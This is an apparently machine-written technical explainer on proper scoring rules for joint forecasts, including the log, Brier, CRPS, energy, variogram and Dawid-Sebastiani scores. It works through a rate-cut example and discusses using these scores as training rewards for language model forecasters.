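# Scoring joint forecasts when training and evaluating language model forecasters

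## What a joint forecast is and what a scoring rule does

A joint forecast is a single probability distribution over several quantities, which also describes how they depend on one another. A scoring rule is a function that turns a forecast and the outcome into a number. Meteorologists and statisticians developed scoring rules to compare forecasters, and AI researchers now also use them as rewards for training language models to forecast.

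Take a central bank that will cut its interest rate at some point in the coming year. The cut may come early or late, and it may be small or large. Suppose the true probabilities are these:

| | Small cut | Large cut | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The totals along the edges of the table are the marginals, which give the distribution of each quantity taken alone. In this example, the cut is as likely to come early as late, and as likely to be small as large. Dependence is whatever the table contains beyond its marginals. Here a late cut is large with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, while an early cut is large with probability 0.2, perhaps because a bank that waits has more catching up to do.

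A forecast that puts 0.25 in every cell has the right marginals but the wrong dependence, because it makes a late cut no more likely to be large than an early one. Every table of the form (a, 0.5 − a, 0.5 − a, a), with a from 0 to 0.5, has these same marginals, so all of these tables give the same answer to every question about timing alone or size alone.

The error costs money for anyone whose loss depends on both quantities. Suppose a company has floating-rate debt and a pension fund. If the cut comes late, the company pays an extra 1 million in interest, and if the cut is large, its pension promises become 1 million more expensive. Its expected loss is 1 million under either forecast, because the average of a sum depends only on the marginals. But if the company has reserves of 1.5 million, it can survive either loss but not both. Its true chance of failing is then 0.4, while under the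 rival forecast it is 0.25. A lender who loses money only when the cut is both early and large would instead overestimate the risk, preparing for a probability of 0.25 when the true one is 0.1.

More quantities leave more room for this kind of error. Ten yes-or-no events have ten marginal probabilities, but their joint table has 1,024 probabilities, which must sum to one, so 1,023 of them are free.

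Language models have mostly shown their forecasting skill on one question at a time. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) judged that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He put conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges, such as how the chance of a stock market crash changes if one party wins the election. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) is consistent with his first point. Ten professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that scores models on unresolved questions, found that the models of that time did significantly worse on questions that combined two events. Nobody had put the combined questions to people, though, so for the human comparison the benchmark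 multiplied people's separate answers as if the events were independent.

### Proper and strictly proper

Nobody observes the table of true probabilities, so a scoring rule has to work from the single cell that occurs, such as one in which the bank cuts. We therefore care about the score a forecaster can expect on average. Scores here are losses, so lower is better, and a reward is the negative of a loss.

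A carelessly chosen scoring rule can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a die. Suppose the loss is one minus the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and the true chance of a six is 1/6. Reporting 1/6 gives an expected loss of 0.28, reporting 5% gives 0.20, and reporting zero gives 0.17, the lowest possible. Under this rule, forecasters minimize their expected loss by rounding their belief to 0 or 1.

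A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report is worse. In symbols, write S(P, Q) for the expected loss of someone who reports P when the outcome follows Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper rule as one with S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q, and a strictly proper rule as one where equality holds only at P = Q. The idea is older than the name. Glenn Brier set out in 1950 to find a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and John McCarthy stated the condition clearly in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. (Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards, so their inequality points the other way.)

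Brier's own rule is the simplest example. For one yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared error of the probability: (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. To see that it is strictly proper, let q be the forecaster's belief and p the report. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, and the second doesn't depend on the report, so the honest report is the only one that minimizes the expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel call the first term the divergence, which is the extra loss from misreporting, and the second the entropy, which is the loss that remains even for a perfect forecaster.

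Suppose the cut has come late and the question is whether it will be large, with a true probability of 0.8. An honest report of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a report of 1 and 0.25 for a report of 0.5. Propriety makes the honest report best on average, but the report of 1 still has a lower loss whenever the cut is large, which happens four times out of five.

Whether a scoring rule is strictly proper depends on what it is meant to elicit. The sum of a Brier score for timing and a Brier score for size is strictly proper for the two marginals, but only proper for the joint forecast. No table has a better expected score than the true one, but the table with 0.25 in every cell ties with it because it has the same marginals.

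### The log score and the CRPS

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. With the same forecast of 0.8 for a large cut, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the cut is large and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it is small. The log score is also strictly proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. In Metaculus' examples, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss from 0.01 to 0.001 when the forecaster is right and raises it from 4.6 to 6.9 when the forecaster is wrong. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of zero has an infinite loss. For a continuous quantity, the score uses the probability density at the outcome instead of the probability, and Metaculus adds a small constant to every density to keep the worst losses finite.

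The log score's harshness matters when no forecaster is perfect. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1, and one forecaster reports 0.01 while another reports 0.25. Under the Brier score the first does better, with an expected penalty 0.008 above that of an honest report, compared with 0.023 for the second. Under the log score the second does better, with an excess of 0.07 compared with 0.14 for the first. Both rules are strictly proper, so both would rank an honest 0.1 first. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements persist even with infinite data, so the choice of rule determines which errors count as small.

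Many forecasts concern a number, such as how many months pass before the cut. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the squared error of the cumulative distribution:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if the outcome y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is therefore the Brier score for "the cut comes within x months", added up over every x. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. For these distributions, it equals the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast.

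The second form makes the CRPS easy to compute from an ensemble, a finite set of samples that represents a forecast distribution. Suppose the ensemble has three members, 2, 3 and 7 months, and the cut comes after 3 months. The distances to the outcome are 1, 0 and 4, with a mean of 1.67. The mean distance between members, taken over all nine ordered pairs (including each member paired with itself), is 2.22, and half of that is 1.11. The CRPS is therefore 1.67 − 1.11, or about 0.56 months. A forecaster who gave only the ensemble mean of 4 months would have a CRPS of 1 month, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error.

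The log score is hard to apply here because it needs a density, and three samples don't have one. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018) describe the usual fix, which is to smooth the samples into a density. They warn that if the outcome lands in the tail, the score can depend heavily on how much smoothing the analyst chose.

### Calibration and sharpness

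A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply, so that events given a probability of 0.3 happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue that a forecaster should maximize sharpness subject to calibration, and use a simulation to show why calibration alone is not enough.

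In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each day has a state μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the day's outcome is then normal with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and forecasts that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and forecasts the long-run distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 2. Gneiting and colleagues ran 10,000 days and checked where in each forecast distribution the outcome fell. For a calibrated forecaster these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they did so for both, so this standard check could not distinguish the two forecasters. The expected CRPS, a proper score, is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for the climatological one, because a proper score penalizes vagueness as well as miscalibration.

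Whether a joint forecast looks calibrated also depends on which events one checks. Over many cases like the rate cut, the rival forecast is perfectly calibrated on timing and size separately, but it assigns a 25% probability to "early and small", which happens 40% of the time.

### Using a score as a training reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that answers with high reward become more likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an open-weight language model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from news events. One was whether the March 2026 report would show a yearly rise of at least 4.0% in US consumer prices. The model received only information from before a cutoff date, and later news settled the answer.

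For each question, the model generates eight rollouts. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the model, here some reasoning that ends in a probability. In one of the training runs, the reward was the negative Brier score of that final probability, and the reasoning itself was not scored. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight rollouts from each rollout's reward to get that rollout's advantage. It then updates the model's weights to make text with a positive advantage more probable and text with a negative advantage less probable. The general method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and some versions also rescale the advantages within each group of rollouts.

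Here is the arithmetic for a group of four rollouts, with a last column for the average over many questions that look alike to the model and of which 70% come true:

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | −0.175 | +0.225 | −0.055 |
| 0.5 | −0.065 | +0.135 | −0.005 |
| 0.7 | +0.095 | −0.105 | +0.035 |
| 0.8 | +0.145 | −0.255 | +0.025 |

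On any one question, the update favors the rollout with the most extreme forecast in the right direction. The pull toward 0.7 appears only in the last column. A proper score therefore rewards honest forecasts on average over many questions, but any single update is noisy.

### The forms a joint answer can take

Most forecasts collected from language models describe one quantity at a time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and matches each kind of answer with a score: the Brier or log score for event probabilities, the CRPS for the distribution of a number, the pinball loss (a lopsided absolute error) for quantiles, and ordinary error measures for single best guesses. The forecasting method *LEAP* (2026), for instance, has the model give fixed quantiles for a number, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and a list of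 probabilities for a multiple-choice question. A joint forecast must also describe how several quantities vary together, and a model can supply one in four ways.

The most direct way to state a joint forecast is a table with a probability for every cell. For the rate cut, that means four numbers that sum to 1. A table can express any dependence, but it soon gets too large to write out. Researchers can also collect the cells through separate questions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) does this for pairs of financial assets, using some prompts about the probability that one asset's return falls in a given range and others about the probability that two assets' returns fall in given ranges on the same day. Probabilities collected this way may not be coherent, meaning that they could not all come from one distribution. For example, a model might give a late cut a probability of 0.5 and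 a cut that is both late and large a probability of 0.6, which is incoherent because every cut that is both late and large is also a late cut.

A model can instead name a family of distributions and give its parameters. Two normally distributed quantities need two means, two spreads and one correlation, and ten quantities need 65 numbers. The family and parameters define a density, so the log score applies directly. However, the family limits the shape of the forecast. A bivariate normal distribution has a single hump, so it can't describe a bank that will make either a small move early or a large move late, and rarely anything in between.

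The third form is a chain of conditional answers. The model gives a probability of 0.5 that the cut is late, then a probability that it is large, 0.8 if it is late and 0.2 if it is early. Multiplication then gives the whole table (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for late and large). Any three probabilities given this way are coherent. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) used roughly this form for company takeovers in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*. Their model gave probabilities that a deal closes as announced, loses out to a higher bid or collapses, and then the number of days to completion, assuming the deal closes. Because it gave a single number of days and not a distribution, its answer was not a full joint forecast. The researchers also scored the parts separately, with Brier scores for the outcome and a percentage error for the days.

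In the last form, repeated sampling, someone makes the same request many times, and the model answers each time with one concrete scenario, such as "late and large". The answers form an ensemble. If the model samples well, about 40 of 100 answers will be "early and small". This method works for any number of quantities without a table or formula, but it requires enough answers. With only eight, a combination with a true probability of 0.1 will be missing from the ensemble 43% of the time.

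A model that can write down the right table of probabilities may still sample from it badly. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For five of six common families of distributions, it named the family and parameters correctly at least 90% of the time, but its own samples were far from matching the distributions. When told to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005, it put a probability of 0.678 on heads. A good score for a model's stated probabilities is therefore weak evidence that it samples well.

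The form of the answer also determines whether a rollout is a complete forecast. When the model states a table, parameters or a full chain, each rollout is a complete forecast and can be scored on its own. When it answers with scenarios, each rollout is a single draw, and only the group of rollouts makes up a forecast. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* that rewarding each numerical answer for its own closeness to the outcome penalizes variation between the answers, even where the uncertainty is real.

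## Scores that judge the whole joint distribution

A rule that is strictly proper for the joint distribution can tell the two rate-cut forecasts apart, which separate scores for timing and size can't do because the forecasts have the same marginals. Such rules differ in what the forecaster must supply and in which of two imperfect forecasts scores better.

### The joint log score

The joint log score applies the log score to the whole combination that occurred:

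LogS(P, y) = −ln p(y₁, …, y_d).

Here y₁ to y_d are the outcomes of the d quantities. For continuous quantities, p is the joint density. If the cut comes late and is large, the true forecast has a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.92, and the independent forecast, which assigns 0.25 to every cell, has a loss of 1.39. If the cut comes late but is small, the true forecast has the higher loss, 2.30 against 1.39. The two more likely combinations, early and small or late and large, together occur 80% of the time, so the expected loss of the true forecast is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 1.19, compared with 1.39 for the independent forecast.

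To see what the gap measures, write t for timing and s for size. The independent forecast gives each cell the probability p(t)p(s), so its expected loss exceeds that of the true forecast by

Σ p(t, s) ln [p(t, s) / (p(t) p(s))] = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193.

This sum is the mutual information between timing and size, which measures how much knowing one improves a forecast of the other. It is zero only if the two are independent. For two jointly normal quantities with correlation ρ, it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.14 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.51 when ρ = 0.8.

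The joint log score is also the sum of the log scores on a chain of conditional answers. In the example, the loss on timing averages 0.69 and the loss on size given timing averages 0.50. The total is the same if the model expresses the same forecast as size first and then timing given size. A chain therefore always gets the same score as the table it implies.

Gneiting and Raftery point out that the difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to everything that happened. The statistician I. J. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence. Over ten independent rate cuts like this one, the true forecast would lead by 1.93 on average, which corresponds to a ratio of about 7 to 1.

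For continuous quantities, a log score means little on its own because it depends on the units. Switching from months to days divides every density by about 30, which adds ln 30 ≈ 3.4 to every forecaster's loss. The differences between forecasters don't change, so it makes sense to report the score as information gained over a baseline, such as historical frequencies.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that the log score is the only differentiable proper rule that depends solely on the probability or density the forecast assigns to the outcome. Researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. Gneiting and Raftery cite José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count. They also cite atmospheric scientists who wanted credit for near misses. Under the log score, a forecaster who put most of the probability one week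 away from the actual date does no better than one who put it a year away, if both gave the actual date the same probability.

The log score gives an infinite loss when an outcome with a forecast probability of zero occurs, which is a serious problem for forecasts built by repeated sampling. Suppose a model samples perfectly from the true rate-cut table, and someone builds a forecast by counting eight of its answers. About one time in ten, the combination that occurs will be missing from those eight answers, so even a perfect sampler will get an infinite loss. Smoothing the counts prevents this, but the smoothing affects the score more as the number of quantities grows, because the samples cover a smaller share of the cells.

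### The Brier score over joint cells

The Brier score extends to a joint table by treating each cell as one possible answer:

BS(P, y) = Σₖ (pₖ − 1{y = k})² = 1 − 2p_y + Σₖ pₖ².

The sum runs over all cells k, and p_y is the probability of the cell that occurred. With two cells, the score is twice the one-event Brier score, because it counts the error on both "yes" and "no". For the rate cut, the true forecast has an expected loss of 0.66 and the independent one 0.75. The gap is the sum of the squared errors in the independent forecast's four probabilities, 4 × 0.15² = 0.09.

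The Brier score never exceeds 2, so giving the actual outcome zero probability adds only a limited loss. Eight samples from a perfect forecaster still have an expected loss of 0.74, barely better than the independent table's 0.75, because eight answers give only rough frequencies and the score penalizes the sampling error. Weather forecasters use fair scores to remove this penalty.

When a forecaster treats quantities as independent, the joint log score is the sum of the separate log scores. Parry (2016), in *Extensive scoring rules*, calls this property extensive. The Brier score lacks it. The two-cell Brier scores for timing and size are 0.5 each and add up to 1, while the independent table's joint Brier score is 0.75. An evaluator therefore can't subtract the marginal Brier scores from the joint one and read the remainder as a score for dependence.

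Brier scores also get closer together as the number of possible combinations of outcomes grows. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations. If one forecaster gives every combination the same probability, and another correctly rules out half of them and spreads the probability evenly over the rest, their Brier scores are 0.999 and 0.998, while their log scores are 6.93 and 6.24. The Brier score still ranks the two forecasters correctly, but other terms in a training reward can easily outweigh a difference of 0.001.

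For continuous quantities, the analogous rule is the quadratic score, ∫ f(x)² dx − 2f(y), where f is the joint density. Meng, Taylor and colleagues (2020) say in *Scoring Functions for Multivariate Distributions and Level Sets* that one advantage of this rule over the log score is that it allows densities of zero. But it still requires a density, and also the integral of its square over the whole space. Neither the quadratic score nor the Brier score over cells gives credit for a near miss.

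### The energy score

Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities. It is the mean distance from forecast samples to the outcome, minus half the mean distance between samples:

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance. Without the subtracted term, a model would do best by giving the same central answer every time. Park and colleagues raised this problem with rewarding each answer separately for its closeness to the outcome.

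To apply the rule to the rate cut, we can code early as 0 and late as 1, and small as 0 and large as 1. If a model answers "early and small" twice, "early and large" once and "late and large" once, and the cut turns out to be late and large, the distances from the answers to the outcome are 1.41, 1.41, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.957. The mean distance over all sixteen ordered pairs of answers is 0.729. Subtracting half of that, 0.364, from 0.957 gives an energy score of 0.593.

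Four of those sixteen pairs match an answer with itself, so their distance is zero. Leaving them out gives 0.471, an unbiased estimate of the score the model's underlying distribution would get. *Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion* (2026) gives the difference between the two versions as b/(2K), where K is the number of samples and b is the mean distance between different samples. Here the difference is 0.971/8, or 0.121.

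These are the expected losses of the two full tables:

| Score | True forecast | Independent forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log scores for timing and size, added | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Joint log score | 1.194 | 1.386 |
| Brier score over four cells | 0.660 | 0.750 |
| Energy score | 0.400 | 0.427 |

For these two forecasts, the difference in energy score is exactly 0.29 times the difference in Brier score, whichever cell occurs. An evaluator would therefore need the same number of rate cuts to tell the forecasts apart under either score. This equivalence doesn't hold for larger problems, where simulation studies have compared how well the scores detect errors.

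### Why it is strictly proper, and when

Reducing the energy score to the CRPS helps show why it is strictly proper. Each outcome can be plotted as a point on a plane, with timing on one axis and size on the other. A point's position along any given direction is then a weighted sum of timing and size. The straight-line distance between two points is proportional to the distance between their positions along a direction, averaged over all directions. The energy score is therefore proportional to the average CRPS of the forecasts for these weighted sums, taken over all directions.

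The CRPS is strictly proper, so no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution on any weighted sum of the outcomes. A forecast that matches the true distribution's expected overall score must therefore have the right distribution for every weighted sum, and by a theorem of Harald Cramér and Herman Wold, only the true joint distribution does. Gneiting and Raftery reach the same conclusion using characteristic functions, which describe a distribution in terms of waves instead of probabilities.

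In the rate-cut example, the two forecasts score the same along either axis, where only one quantity counts, but differently on the sum of the two quantities. The true probabilities that the sum is 0, 1 or 2 are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while the independent forecast gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The expected CRPS for the sum is 0.480 for the true forecast and 0.525 for the independent one. The scores differ little in directions close to either axis, so averaging over directions dilutes the effect of dependence. *Dependence uncertainty bounds for the energy score* (2020) bounds this effect. For two quantities that are each uniform between 0 and 1, the mean distance between two draws from the same joint distribution is between 0.471 and 0.524, whatever the dependence.

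The energy score is strictly proper only if the forecast and the true distribution both have a finite mean distance from the origin. Some quantities don't meet this condition. For example, if the chance that a war kills more than x people falls off like x^(−0.8), the mean number of deaths is infinite. The general energy score raises every distance to a power β between 0 and 2, and requires the mean of ‖X‖^β to be finite instead. For the war, β = 0.5 would work. The usual choice is β = 1, but *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) relays the advice to choose a small β for heavy-tailed data.

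For the energy score to be strictly proper, β must be below 2. At β = 2, the second term cancels the variance in the first, leaving only the squared distance from the forecast mean to the outcome, so every forecast with the right mean ties. If an evaluator sums the absolute differences on each coordinate instead of using the straight-line distance, the energy score with β = 1 becomes the sum of the separate CRPSs and is unaffected by the dependence between coordinates. Waghmare and Ziegel's general statement includes this case as strictly proper, but it can't be, because the two rate-cut forecasts would tie.

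The energy score needs only samples, so it suits models that answer with scenarios. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) notes that exact formulas are generally unavailable, so even someone who has a density usually computes the score by sampling from it. The number of distances between samples grows with the square of the number of samples. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) also uses a faster version that pairs each sample with only one other. With 100 samples, this reduces the number of distances from 4,950 to 50 but makes the estimate noisier. For a language model, generating 100 answers takes far more compute than calculating 4,950 distances, so there is little reason to use fewer pairs.

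### Units and rescaling

The energy score is a distance, so it is easy to interpret when all the quantities share a unit. *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008), which applies the score to surface winds, notes that it has the same unit as the observed variable and allows a direct comparison between single-valued and probabilistic forecasts. Changing the unit of all coordinates together does not change how forecasts rank. With β = 1, for example, converting every wind component from meters per second to kilometers per hour multiplies every score by 3.6.

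Many joint forecasts mix units. In *Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion*, each sample predicts five magnetic quantities for each of twelve missing bins. Errors in the vector components are measured in nanotesla, while errors in the variance of the field's strength are measured in nanotesla squared.

The choice of units can change which errors the energy score penalizes most. Suppose a late rate cut comes 180 days after an early one, and a large cut is 0.25 percentage points bigger than a small one. If an evaluator computes the energy score in days and percentage points, the true forecast has an expected loss of 45.02, and ignoring the dependence adds only 0.011. Getting the dependence right but giving an early cut a probability of 0.51 instead of the true 0.50 adds 0.018, so a trivial timing error is penalized more than missing the dependence entirely.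 If timing and size are each coded as 0 or 1, the timing error adds about 0.0001 and ignoring the dependence adds 0.026.

The evaluator therefore has to rescale the coordinates. *A new test for the multivariate two-sample problem* uses the same kind of distance to test whether two samples come from one distribution. It proposes subtracting each coordinate's mean in the pooled sample and dividing by its standard deviation, which keeps one coordinate from dominating the distance. But if the pool contains the forecaster's own samples, the forecaster can influence the scale.

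Dividing the CRPS by the forecast's own standard deviation rewards forecasters for overstating their uncertainty. Suppose a quantity is normal with standard deviation 1. An honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.56 under this score. A forecaster who doubles the stated standard deviation has an expected loss of 0.33, and even wider forecasts have lower expected losses.

Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome also makes it improper. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) explains that the best report is then a reweighted version of the forecaster's belief. Suppose a forecaster believes a cut will come after either 2 or 10 months, with equal probability, and the evaluator divides the CRPS by the actual number of months to get a relative error. The best report then gives 2 months a probability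 of 0.83.

The scale should therefore come from something fixed before anyone forecasts, such as the standard deviation of past outcomes or a range written into the question. Choosing it still means judging how many days of error are as bad as one percentage point, and a different judgment can reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasts.

### Kernel scores

The energy score and the Brier score over cells are both kernel scores. A kernel score has the form

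S(P, y) = E h(X, y) − ½ E h(X, X′),

where the kernel h(x, y) measures how different two outcomes are. The energy score uses the straight-line distance. If h is instead 0 for two outcomes in the same cell and 1 for any two in different cells, the formula gives exactly half the Brier score. The Brier score is thus a kernel score under which all wrong cells are equally far from the right one. An evaluator can choose anything in between, for instance by treating two adjacent months as more alike than two months half a year apart.

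The measure of difference h must be conditionally negative definite. This means that for any finite set of outcomes with weights that sum to zero, if h for each pair of outcomes is multiplied by both outcomes' weights, the total over all pairs is never positive. Subtracting one forecast from another gives such a set of weights, because each forecast's probabilities sum to one. The condition therefore ensures that misreporting never improves the expected score, which makes the score proper. The score is strictly proper if the total is zero only when the two forecasts are identical.

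A common alternative to plain distance is the Gaussian kernel, h(x, y) = 1 − exp(−‖x − y‖²/λ), which levels off at 1 for outcomes far apart. Because it is bounded, it needs no finite moments, and one extreme outcome can't dominate an average. However, the evaluator must choose λ. When the outcomes are cells of a table, a very small λ makes all distinct cells equally distant, as in the Brier score. A very large λ makes the kernel nearly proportional to squared distance, so the score depends on little besides the mean. The energy score has no scale parameter. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, up to a constant factor, energy scores are the only kernel scores that treat all locations and directions alike and rank forecasts the same way when all coordinates are rescaled by the same factor.

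Kernel scores also penalize two opposite mistakes equally. Under the Brier score, the penalty is 0.09 both for ignoring the dependence in the rate-cut table and for reporting that table when timing and size are really independent. Under the log score, the penalty is 0.19 for missing the dependence and 0.22 for inventing it. This gap grows as the dependence gets stronger. If the likelier cells have probabilities of 0.49 each and the others 0.01 each, the log score penalty is 0.60 for missing the dependence and 1.27 for inventing it, while the Brier penalty is 0.23 for either mistake. A forecaster who is unsure whether two quantities are linked therefore has more reason to avoid extreme tables under the log score than under a kernel score.

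### The multivariate CRPS

Gneiting and Raftery also proposed a more literal extension of the CRPS. The joint cumulative distribution F(z) is the probability that every quantity is at or below its own threshold, such as "the cut comes within 6 months and is no larger than 0.25 points". The multivariate CRPS adds up the squared errors of these probabilities:

MCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² w(z) dz.

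The indicator is 1 if every outcome is at or below its threshold, and w(z) is the weight on each combination of thresholds. The score is a weighted sum of Brier scores for joint events.

Without the weights, the integral is generally infinite when there are two or more quantities. As the size threshold grows, the event "within 6 months and no larger than this" approaches "within 6 months". The forecast's error on that event doesn't shrink to zero, so the unweighted total keeps growing. Gneiting and Raftery show that the score is strictly proper if the total weight is finite and every region of the outcome space has positive weight.

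With 0/1 coordinates and a weight of 1 on each combination of thresholds, the score depends on three events: "early", "small", and "early and small". Both forecasts have an expected loss of 0.25 on "early" and 0.25 on "small". On "early and small", the true forecast has an expected loss of 0.24 and the independent one 0.2625, so the totals are 0.74 and 0.7625. If the evaluator puts no weight on the joint event, the two totals are equal.

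Because the weights apply to events, the score never combines days and percentage points into one distance, and the evaluator can put the most weight on the thresholds that matter for a decision. However, someone has to choose a weight for every combination of thresholds. The score also depends on the direction in which each quantity is measured. Reversing the size scale, for example, replaces "early and small" with "early and large". Researchers have rarely used the rule. In 2020, Meng and colleagues knew of only one other paper that had taken it up since Gneiting and Raftery.

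## Scores that judge chosen features of a joint forecast

Under the energy score, ignoring the dependence between timing and size adds only 0.026 to the expected loss. An evaluator who cares mainly about dependence can instead score a feature that reflects it, such as how far apart two quantities will be. Such rules are usually proper but not strictly proper, because two different joint forecasts can match on the chosen feature.

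### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, proposed the best-known rule of this kind. It borrows from the variogram, which geostatisticians use to describe how much values at two places differ. The variogram score is the squared error in the predicted size of the differences between pairs of quantities:

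VS(P, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)².

The sum runs over all pairs, X is a draw from the forecast, and the weights wᵢⱼ are zero or positive. Many papers count each pair twice, which doubles the score but doesn't change any ranking. The exponent p is the order of the score, usually 0.5 or 1. A lower order gives less weight to large differences, which makes the score more robust to outliers, according to the software documentation for *variogram_score_multivariate*.

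For the rate cut, we code timing as 0 for early and 1 for late, and size as 0 for small and 1 for large. The two codes differ if the cut is early and large or late and small, and the true probability of this is 0.2. With order 1, the variogram score is the Brier score for the event that the codes differ. The true forecast has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The independent forecast gives the event a probability of 0.5, so its loss is always 0.25.

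Another forecaster might give "early and small" a probability of 0.8, the two mixed cells 0.1 each, and "late and large" zero. The codes again differ with probability 0.2, so the expected loss is still 0.16, even though this forecast contains almost no dependence and rules out an outcome that happens 40% of the time. A forecaster can therefore get a good variogram score while getting the dependence wrong.

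A useful test from *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) is to shuffle the samples separately for each quantity, which keeps the marginals but destroys the dependence, and then check how much worse the score gets. Shuffling raises the expected loss of the true rate-cut forecast from 0.16 to 0.25, but it raises the loss of the forecast that rules out a late, large cut by only 0.0004.

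The expected loss from misreporting is the weighted sum of the squared errors in the mean differences, so the variogram score is proper whenever these squares have finite averages. With order 0.5 the quantities need finite means, and with order 1 they need finite variances. The score is not strictly proper for general joint forecasts, because every forecast with the right mean differences ties with the truth. Three kinds of error can go unpunished:

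- Shifting every quantity by the same amount changes no differences. A model that forecasts the dates of several milestones could put all of them a year too late.
- The absolute value discards the sign. Predicting that A comes two months before B scores the same as predicting that B comes two months before A.
- Only the mean of each difference counts. If a gap is equally likely to be one month or three, a forecaster who is certain of two months has the same expected loss at order 1 as an honest one.

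Scheuerer and Hamill also considered applying the CRPS to each absolute difference, which fixes the last problem. In the example, the honest forecast of the gap then has an expected loss of 0.5 months, and the certain one a loss of 1 month. An evaluator who also wants to keep the sign can score the signed difference. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) do this with both the CRPS and the energy score in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*. They advise combining any score based on differences with one that constrains the values themselves.

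The variogram score needs only samples, but a small ensemble adds sampling error. With eight samples from the true rate-cut forecast, the expected loss rises from 0.16 to 0.18. Lang and colleagues give a fair version of the score that removes this increase.

Differences make most sense when the quantities share a unit, as temperatures at neighboring weather stations do. If an evaluator measures the rate cut's timing in days and its size in percentage points, as in the energy score example, ignoring the dependence between them adds 0.006 to an expected loss of about 8,078. The variogram score therefore needs the same kind of fixed rescaling as the energy score.

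### The Dawid-Sebastiani score

The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses the forecast's means and covariances:

DSS(P, y) = ln det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

Here μ is the vector of forecast means and Σ is the forecast covariance matrix. The second term is the squared distance from the mean to the outcome, measured relative to the forecast's spread and correlations. A forecaster can shrink this term by claiming more uncertainty, but doing so increases the first term. If the forecast is normal, the score is twice the log score, apart from a constant.

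In the rate-cut example, the true and independent forecasts both have means of 0.5 and variances of 0.25. The true forecast has a covariance of 0.15 and an expected loss of −1.22, while the independent one has zero covariance and an expected loss of −0.77. The forecast that rules out a late, large cut has a much higher expected loss, 5.17, because its means are wrong and its variances are too small.

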